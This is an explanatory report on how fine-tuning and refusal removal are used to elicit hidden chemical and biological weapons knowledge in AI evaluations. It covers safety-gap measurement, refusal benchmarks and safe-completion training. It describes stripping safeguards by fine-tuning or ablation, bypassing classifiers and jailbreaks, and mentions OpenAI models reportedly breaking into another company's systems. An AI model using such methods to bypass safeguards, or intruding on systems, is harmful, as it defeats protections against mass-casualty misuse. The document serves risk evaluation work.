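# Fine-tuning as an elicitation method in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

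## What is the difference between what a model will say and what it can do?

Developers of large AI models and outside testers try to measure how much a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most of these evaluations give the model questions or tasks, score its answers and compare the results with those of human experts. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal earns no points, so the score can understate what a model can do. Evaluators therefore use elicitation, which means any effort to get a model to show the most it can do on a test. One form of elicitation is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model.

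OpenAI's gpt-oss shows the problem at its plainest. It is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Before releasing it, the company ran it on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, put the human expert score at roughly 20%. The released model scored 0.0, because it refused to answer. A zero of that kind carries no information about what the model knew. A model with no biology in it at all would have got the same mark, and so would a model better than the experts. (After the team had trained the refusals away and tuned the model for biology, it scored above the experts.)

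### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters until it predicts each next fragment of a word well. The model learns most of its biology and chemistry at this stage. Developers can try to keep out the most dangerous material. OpenAI, for example, filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining text of gpt-oss and cut the weight of several biology datasets by about half. The result, called a pretrained model, continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

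Assistant training turns the predictor into a model that replies to users. The developer trains it on sample conversations and rewards useful answers. Refusal training uses the same methods on different material to teach the model to politely decline dangerous requests. The public gets the resulting refusal-trained model. Refusal training changes the model's replies but does not remove the knowledge of biology stored in its parameters, so a model that refuses can still hold much of that knowledge.

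Fine-tuning comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Assistant training and refusal training are both fine-tuning, and a later round of training can undo much of what an earlier round taught. Some developers use this to build a helpful-only model, a version of the same system that complies with requests, and keep it unreleased for testing.

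### "Base model", and why a pretrained model may refuse too

In many papers, "base model" means the pretrained model, before any training as an assistant, but in others it means whatever model the experimenters started from. When Wallace and colleagues write "base gpt-oss", they mean the model before their extra fine-tuning. OpenAI had already trained that model to browse the web and to refuse. A reader who assumes the first meaning will think the comparison began from a model without refusal training, and will misjudge what the fine-tuning changed.

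Testing the pretrained model instead of the refusal-trained one doesn't fully avoid refusals, because pretrained models also refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small pretrained models and to their chat versions. The pretrained models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models' refusals were not just random failures. They counted replies that opened with stock phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals, which probably misses some.

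It is not settled why a text predictor would refuse harmful requests. Two of the three models were trained on text gathered after ChatGPT came out, which may have included many of ChatGPT's own refusals. But the third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on older text and still refused about half the time, though its refusals were blunter and more of its other responses were nonsense. Readers of the post suggested that a model sold as "base" may already have had a little assistant training, because companies now filter their pretraining text and sometimes mix in artificial instruction-and-answer examples. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, an older model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests, and 100% when given an opening line describing a polite assistant.

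The exact rates are uncertain, and they come from small models that are now old. An evaluator who tests a pretrained model still has to count its refusals, though. The model may also score low because pretrained models often follow instructions badly.

### Capability, propensity and the filters around a model

Evaluators call what a model can do its capability, and what it tends to do its propensity. A refusal rate measures propensity. Wallace and colleagues criticise the developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts, since anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly distinguishes whether a model behaves as intended from what it could enable a particular actor to accomplish. Good behaviour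 and danger can each be present without the other. For example, a model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous even though it is, in one sense, well behaved.

A recent product comes close to a controlled demonstration of this difference. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations, and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, with no added training. The two differ in the limit on what they will answer and in who may use them. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. Because the parameters are identical, the 15-point gap is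 hard to attribute to a difference in knowledge.

OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. For GPT-Rosalind-6 that gives 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as a sign of High capability, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. The model would presumably get some of the refused questions wrong, but 85.0% is the most it could have scored on that test by answering them.

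A user of a public model can also be blocked by a classifier, a separate program that the provider runs to check requests and replies. Anthropic's web page logging changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a plan from October 2024 in which one classifier reads the prompt, another scores the reply while the model is still producing it, and slower monitors look for anything the first two missed. To the user, a classifier's block can look much like a model's refusal. But the classifier runs on the provider's servers, so a person who holds a copy of the parameters can run the model without it. That person would still have to train out the model's refusals, because they are part of the parameters.

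Testing only the finished product can also make the model itself look more cautious than it is. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, received several variants of one OpenAI model before its release in November 2026. Some had full safeguards, one had the biology filters switched off, and one had neither filters nor trained refusals. One task was to help get round the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the variants with full safeguards refused every request, while the variant with only the biology filters off refused 2.1%. The filters had provided nearly all the protection on this task, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request without them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the filters off.

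### Why the hidden part matters

A model's hidden knowledge matters in practice because safeguards sometimes fail. SecureBio points out that users can get past classifiers with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a safeguard, and that providers may switch classifiers off for trusted customers. With GPT-Rosalind-6, for example, vetted laboratories get fewer refusals from the same parameters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also allows classifier exemptions for trusted users.

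People outside the provider can also obtain the parameters themselves. If the developer releases the weights openly, it cannot recall the copies. A closed model's parameters would have to be stolen, and Anthropic treats that as a real possibility. It recommends that any frontier developer whose model could help people make such weapons make a safety case that covers theft of the parameters as well as ordinary use of the product.

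For these reasons, OpenAI tests capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, rather than relying on the public version. It commits to this in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety policy that defines the High level, and also to using the best tools and settings available. OpenAI matches its elicitation effort to the access an attacker would have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for a model whose parameters it plans to release. It still treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to use a model's capabilities after release.

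### The thresholds that the tests serve

A test score matters to a developer mainly because of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI sets the High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model at this level needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model reaches the higher Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

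*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the wording of High does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. The number matters because concluding from an exam score that "a novice could do this" requires some judgement about which novices, and how many.

OpenAI may not keep this text. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, a month after it disclosed that its own models had broken into another AI company's systems. The High level was still in use that November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet it for biology and chemistry.

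Anthropic's two thresholds are CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes, explains that CB-1 concerns known weapons. Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High threshold.

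CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. To meet it, a model would have to replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such a weapon. Anthropic also has a different kind of user in mind, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. It revised this definition in May 2026. According to the news site gentic.news, the company judged that its Claude Mythos and Fable 5 models met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections in response to both.

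Nuclear and radiological weapons fit into these schemes less well. OpenAI lists them only as a research category, reasoning that the hard parts of building a nuclear weapon are classified and need scarce materials, so nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. It also prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses the biological tests as the indicator for both. Most public evidence about "CBRN" capability concerns biology.

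### The main kinds of test

The easiest tests to run are multiple-choice proxy benchmarks, which use harmless questions to test skills similar to those a weapons project would need. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has question sets for biology and chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this test with its biology filters off, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of that score, so it measures how well the model did when it answered, not how much help an ordinary user would get.

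Long-form tests require a written answer, so a model is less likely to succeed by guessing. In Gryphon Free Response, another language model grades the answers against a detailed rubric. The test is closer to a real request for help than most proxies are, and it was the only one of the four in-house biology tests on which Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals from gpt-oss. Their TroubleshootingBench is a benign counterpart with short answers. Scientists wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that are not available online, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. The final set has 52 procedures, and twelve experts with PhDs provided the human baseline.

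Newer tests give the model a task instead of a question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two of them. In one, the model estimates whether an unpublished experiment will support a given hypothesis. The other measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, with harmless organisms.

All of these run more or less automatically. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each of its automated tests and treats a higher result as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. It can then check the finding with slower, more expensive methods. In expert red teaming, specialists question the model by hand, follow up on its answers and judge whether its help is any good.

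Human trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available tools. CSIS reports two trials with very different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models did not significantly affect whether they completed a multi-step task.

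## How large is the gap, and why is it wide in biology and chemistry?

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets as released and the best score it can reach with elicitation. To estimate this gap for a refusal-trained model, an evaluator needs both harmless multiple-choice questions, which show roughly what the model knows, and dangerous requests, which show how often it refuses.

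### Compliance multiplied by accuracy

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined the two kinds of test into one number. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to measure effective dangerous capability, meaning a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. Ideally they would have put realistic weapons questions to each model and checked the answers against an expert key. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself help an attacker. So they settled for an estimate:

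effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy on a proxy benchmark

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The team used one language model to write the requests (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyber attacks) and a grading model to sort the replies. Accuracy is measured on WMDP, the proxy benchmark with nearly 4,000 harmless questions. The toolkit picks whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability, so it gets an answer even when the model would most likely have refused to write one.

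The evaluator measures both rates on the released model, removes the safeguards and measures them again. The safety gap is the difference between the two rates multiplied together before the removal and after it. It covers only the part of the elicitation gap that safeguards cause, since better tools or prompts might raise the score further.

A hypothetical model that complies with 5% of dangerous requests and scores 70% on the proxy has an effective dangerous capability of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. Removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% and lowers accuracy slightly, to 68%, so the product becomes 0.95 × 0.68 = 0.646. The safety gap is the difference, 0.611, and all of it comes from compliance, since accuracy fell.

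A weak model, also invented, has the same compliance rates but an accuracy of 30% before fine-tuning and 29% after. The product of its compliance and accuracy rises from 0.015 to about 0.276, a gap of 0.26. In general, if accuracy stays at *a* while compliance rises from *c*₀ to *c*₁, the gap is *a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀), so the same change in compliance produces a larger gap in a more accurate model.

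### What the toolkit found in Llama and Qwen

Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to two open-weight model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, separately, by refusal ablation. Refusal ablation suppresses a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing and needs no training. The table shows the biology results for fine-tuning, with B for billion parameters. The gap in the last column is the product of the published, rounded rates.

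| Model | Accuracy, released | Compliance, released | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Compliance, fine-tuned | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B (3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
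| Qwen 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The gap grows with model size in both families, though not smoothly. It dips at Llama 70B because the released model already complied with 18% of the requests. An earlier 70B release, Llama-3.1, complied with 39% and had a gap of only 0.34. The Llama series mixes three releases, so some of the variation may reflect changes in Meta's refusal training rather than size.

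The gap grows with model size for different reasons in the two families. Between Llama 1B and 405B, accuracy rose by half, and compliance after fine-tuning rose by more than a third. The larger models had more knowledge to elicit, and fine-tuning also worked better on them. In Qwen, the larger released models refused more often. The two smallest complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous requests and the two largest with about a fifth. This difference in refusals accounts for more than half of the widening between Qwen 1.5B and 72B. Fine-tuning made the smallest Qwen model, 0.5B, less accurate and less compliant, so its gap was negative.

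A developer can widen the safety gap just by training better refusals, so a wide gap does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. The product after the safeguards are removed is the relevant measure for a worst case. It rose from 0.33 to 0.68 across the Llama models and from 0.23 to 0.77 across the Qwen models.

The accuracy columns show that fine-tuning changed Llama's biology accuracy by no more than one percentage point at any model size, even though the quality of its open-ended replies fell. This is good evidence that refusal training had left the model's biology knowledge intact.

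The pattern was similar in the other subjects, with a gap for Llama 405B of 0.59 in chemistry and 0.51 in cyber. The released model complied with about 5% of requests in all three subjects, so the gap is smaller than in biology mainly because accuracy on the chemistry and cyber proxies was lower. So in this generation of models, refusals also hid a good deal of cyber knowledge.

Both families date from 2024. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, recorded 88.9% on the same biology proxy for Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The audit is one person's unreviewed work. The score is only about four points higher than those of the 2024 models, probably because the test has little room left. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk as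 close to saturated. With accuracy near its maximum, further gains in accuracy can't raise the product much, and most of the variation among current models will come from compliance.

### How far to trust the product

Multiplying the share of dangerous questions a model can answer by the share it complies with gives the share it actually answers correctly only if the two rates are independent, meaning that the questions it complies with are neither easier nor harder for it than the ones it refuses. If a model can answer half of the questions and complies with half, the product is 0.25. The true value could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only with questions it can't answer, to 0.5, if it complies only with those it can.

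Dependence between compliance and accuracy matters little for a model with strong refusals. If compliance *c* and accuracy *a* both hold for the same set of questions, the share of questions answered correctly is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least *a* + *c* − 1. For the strong invented model, that share is between 0 and 0.05 before refusals are removed and between 0.63 and 0.68 afterwards, so the gap is at least 0.58 however the two rates are related. Dependence matters more when neither rate is close to 0 or 1. For the released Qwen 7B, with compliance of 43% and accuracy of 75%, the share could be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.43.

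Guessing distorts the measure more. On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right by chance, so at 95% compliance it scores about 0.24. Guessing therefore accounts for nearly all of the weak invented model's 0.276. A standard correction subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides the result by 0.75, so pure guessing scores zero. The gap then shrinks from 0.26 to about 0.05 for the weak model and from 0.61 to about 0.51 for the strong one. With the same correction, the gap falls from 0.32 to 0.24 for Llama 1B and from 0.65 to 0.62 for Llama 405B, so it still grows with model size, and more steeply than before.

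A harder problem is that the two rates come from different questions. Compliance is measured on open-ended dangerous requests, and accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would be too high if a model is worse at the dangerous material, which it may be. Epoch AI adds that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than real laboratory work.

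Other errors can make the measured gap too small. The toolkit offers only two ways of removing safeguards, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that its small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do. On Llama 8B, fine-tuning produced a gap of 0.53 and refusal ablation produced 0.73, and the true gap could be larger still. The product works well enough for comparing models and for separating knowledge from willingness, but a score of 0.68 does not mean that an attacker has a 68% chance of getting working help.

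### Why refusals hide so much in these subjects

Developers focus much of their refusal training on biological and chemical weapons, for which their safety policies set thresholds. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. If that figure is right, and the model knows as much biology as its competitors, its gap is about as wide as the measure allows.

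The developers could in principle remove the knowledge instead, but the science is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of vaccine production, whose methods can also be used to make harmful viruses. A model without knowledge of virology would be of little use to people who develop vaccines. Most developers leave the knowledge in and train the model to judge each request.

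*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model without knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. It is still unclear whether such a model would do as well as a knowledgeable one on complicated real tasks.

Biology evaluations also rely unusually heavily on proxies. A cyber evaluator can build a simulated network and test whether the model can break into it. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so evaluators ask harmless questions instead. Models have usually answered those, but the same models refuse realistic questions, as gpt-oss did.

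Harmless questions are now less reliable for this purpose than they were in 2025. When Agarwal sent the WMDP biology questions to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own service, 93.1% came back blank. The same model scored 88.9% on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4% on the full set because filters blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 65.1% on the questions that got through.

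Claude Fable 5 had the same problem on a general science test. Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model, and when they blocked one, an evaluator could either accept a refusal or have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked prompts, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score includes answers from Opus 4.8, so the difference doesn't measure how much of Fable 5's own ability was hidden. But an evaluator who had only the lower score would badly underestimate the model's ability in science.

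### Kimi K3 and cyber testing

Refusals can also have very little effect on a model's measured capability. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyber attacks. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or to attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% on 41 exploit-development tasks. In the network attack it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

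In safety-gap terms, *c*₀ was already close to 1 on these tasks, so removing refusals could have added very little to the score. The testers could therefore take the model's poor results against the American systems as a sign of weaker ability. Better tools or further training might still have raised the score, and the testers describe their results as preliminary.

The width of the gap depends on what a developer chose to guard, and many developers have guarded biology for longer and more strictly than cyber. Refusals can still hide capability in cyber. The same testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to reduce refusals, which would have been unnecessary if those models had attempted everything. Vals AI likewise saw Claude Fable 5 refuse nearly all questions in both biology and cybersecurity. Kimi K3 also has refusals trained into its weights, which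 led it to refuse 86.5% of the unsafe prompts in a general test in Agarwal's audit.

### The gap differs from model to model

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a refusal benchmark from SecureBio, provides the best recent evidence on how much these choices vary. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 biology prompts. A public model should refuse 398 of them, because they concern catastrophic risks or research with serious potential for misuse. It should answer the other 144, though some come close to a dangerous topic. The team sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers. Three grading models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for, and a vague or generic answer counted as a refusal.

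The benchmark uses "compliance" to mean correct behaviour, which on the dangerous prompts means refusing. The toolkit uses the word in the opposite sense, so this paragraph gives refusal rates to avoid confusion. They ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the two models knew the same biology, safeguards would be hiding almost all of it in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and almost none in DeepSeek-V3.1.

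All the open-weight models refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. The highest refusal rate was 47.1%, for gpt-oss-120B. Many of these models have narrow safety gaps, but this is not reassuring because their outputs already include much of the dangerous information they can produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed models.

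Refusal rates also varied between models from the same developer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had a refusal rate of 41.1%, less than half that of Sonnet 4.6. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic applying its strictest protections to its most capable models. Where other developers do the same, the gap will be widest in their most capable models.

Refusals also vary by topic. On one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. Anthropic's models tended to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, while recent OpenAI and Google models answered more of the conceptual questions. An evaluator who asks only about concepts could therefore get a full set of answers from a model that would refuse to help with a procedure.

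The choice of prompts can change the apparent gap for the same model. Llama 3.3 70B refused 82% of the toolkit's biology requests but under 30% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. The toolkit kept only requests that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe, so most were blatant. BioTIER's specialists varied the tone and placed some requests inside plausible research scenarios. The two teams also graded replies differently. Still, if the model answers more than 70% of BioTIER's prompts and its accuracy is 82%, its effective dangerous capability as released is at least 0.57, compared with 0.15 on the toolkit's requests.

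Refusal rates can also change within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed level at 95%. In the first run, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model, but in the second, almost all came from Google's filter. A change like that can widen the gap for users of the service even when the model's parameters stay the same.

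Two further benchmarks support this. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) gave 19 models identical prompts about biological research, and strict refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. The agents refused 7% to 74% of routine biology tasks and 1% to 62% of tasks with a concealed hazard, depending on the model and the software around it. The provider's filter triggered most of these refusals before the agent began to reason.

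### Safe-completion training

A refusal rate is only useful if models either refuse or answer, and OpenAI has moved away from that pattern. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. Older refusal training taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or decline. A user could therefore get a full answer by hiding a harmful purpose behind innocent wording, even if the model would have refused a blunt request for the same information. Safe-completion training judges the model's answer rather than the user's request.

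The method starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to choose among three responses. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects it gives general information without operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, explains briefly why and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

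where *h* is a score for helpfulness and *s* is a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a complete answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of zero. A bare refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training pushes the model towards the general answer.

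The team tested the method on biology with 620 prompts, most of which could have led to a harmful answer if the model had replied in full detail. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The two were equally safe, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for OpenAI's older, refusal-trained o3. These two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain all of the difference in risk.

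Limited answers are difficult for an evaluator to classify, and the size of the gap depends on how they are counted. Suppose that a model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 10, gives limited answers to 85 and answers 5 in full. The compliance rate is 90% if limited answers count as compliance and 5% if they count as refusals. With the 70% accuracy of the earlier example, effective dangerous capability is 0.63 by the first count and 0.035 by the second. Removing the safeguards raises it to 0.646, as before, so the gap is 0.016 by the first count and 0.611 by the second, even though the model's behaviour is the same.

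BioTIER avoids the worst of this problem by counting generic answers as refusals. Its graders still don't check whether a substantive answer is correct or useful, though Marshall and colleagues plan to add that check. A refusal count also doesn't measure how much detail a model left out. For a model with safe-completion training, an evaluator would do better to grade long answers with a detailed rubric before and after removing the safeguards, then compare the scores.

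### Radiological and nuclear evidence

Hardly any of this evidence covers radiological or nuclear risk. WMDP and the toolkit's dangerous requests cover only biology, chemistry and cyber. BioTIER covers only biology, though SecureBio plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear questions in later versions. Meta reports that it assessed its Llama models for all four kinds of weapon, but Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it published neither the methods nor the results. Even the chemistry figures come largely from 312 machine-written requests to models from 2024.

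The reasons for a wide gap in biology may apply only partly to nuclear weapons. Nuclear physics and radiation medicine are dual-use sciences, and a general model will have learned a good deal of both. But if the hardest parts of weapon design are classified, as OpenAI argues, a model trained on public text may have much less weapons knowledge for fine-tuning to reveal. Radiological weapons don't need a nuclear design, so this secrecy gives little reason to expect a small gap for them. Nobody can calculate either gap without a compliance rate and an accuracy score for that subject.

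## Does fine-tuning reveal a hidden capability or teach a new one?

When a refusal-trained model scores higher on a biology test after fine-tuning, it may already have had the knowledge, or the training may have supplied it. The 2024 Llama models are an easy case because their biology accuracy hardly changed when fine-tuning removed many of their refusals. But an evaluator who wants to estimate the worst case will often train the model on biology as well, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and this can increase both the model's willingness to answer and its knowledge.

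A model's score before fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training revealed a hidden capability or taught a new one, because models with and without the capability can start from the same score (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*). The kind of training doesn't settle the question either. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training on good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may only make the model's existing good answers more frequent, especially if the training penalises it for moving far from its original behaviour.

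*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as already having a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of its French, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Roughly the same distinction applies to training. Training a model on a few samples of the kind of answer wanted is like asking it to act as a translator, while training it on a large collection of specialist papers is like giving it the dictionary.

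In many real cases, fine-tuning will do some of both. A model may have already learned all but two steps of a laboratory procedure, so that the same training elicits the steps it has learned and teaches it the missing two.

### Evidence that can separate the two

The simplest evidence is how little training the model needs. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when a model already has a capability, a single example can sometimes elicit a large fraction of its best performance, while teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. One example can be enough because it may only have to indicate which of the model's abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which both "4" and "a simple addition problem" are correct replies. An example can show which reply the questioner wants without teaching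 the model any arithmetic.

Researchers can also limit how many of the model's parameters training can change. In the 2025 paper *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text, which leaves very little room for new knowledge. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 parameters could in principle hold 40 kilobytes.

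Even a small dataset could contain the answers to the test, so an evaluator also has to examine its contents. The cleanest check is to train on unrelated data. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) did this with models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Their biology scores recovered almost completely. The unrelated data could not have supplied the missing biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the parameters.

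*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether gains from fine-tuning carry over to questions outside the fine-tuning data. Deeb and Roger took facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the others. They chose the facts so that nobody could guess the test facts from the training facts. The model recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. Fine-tuning can't have taught it the test facts, because the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

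Carry-over is weaker evidence of a hidden capability when the test measures a general method. A model might learn a way of troubleshooting experiments during fine-tuning and then apply it to experiments that weren't in the training data. The evidence is strongest when the test measures arbitrary facts, such as the ones Deeb and Roger used.

The remaining check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training can teach the skill, and the original model's gain can be explained without hidden knowledge. This is the most direct comparison, but it is also the hardest to arrange because it usually requires training a second model from scratch on text that excludes the subject.

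### Counting the information that training adds

Counting examples is crude, because one example can hold much more information than another. Donoway and colleagues propose to count bits instead. Just before the model trains on each example, the evaluator records the probability *p* that it gives to the correct answer. The cost of that example is −log₂ *p* bits, so an answer at 50% costs 1 bit and an answer at 93% costs about 0.1. The model then trains on the example and goes on to the next. At the end the evaluator adds up the costs and subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

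EDL = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information training put into the model's parameters. In the formula, *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on examples it hasn't seen.

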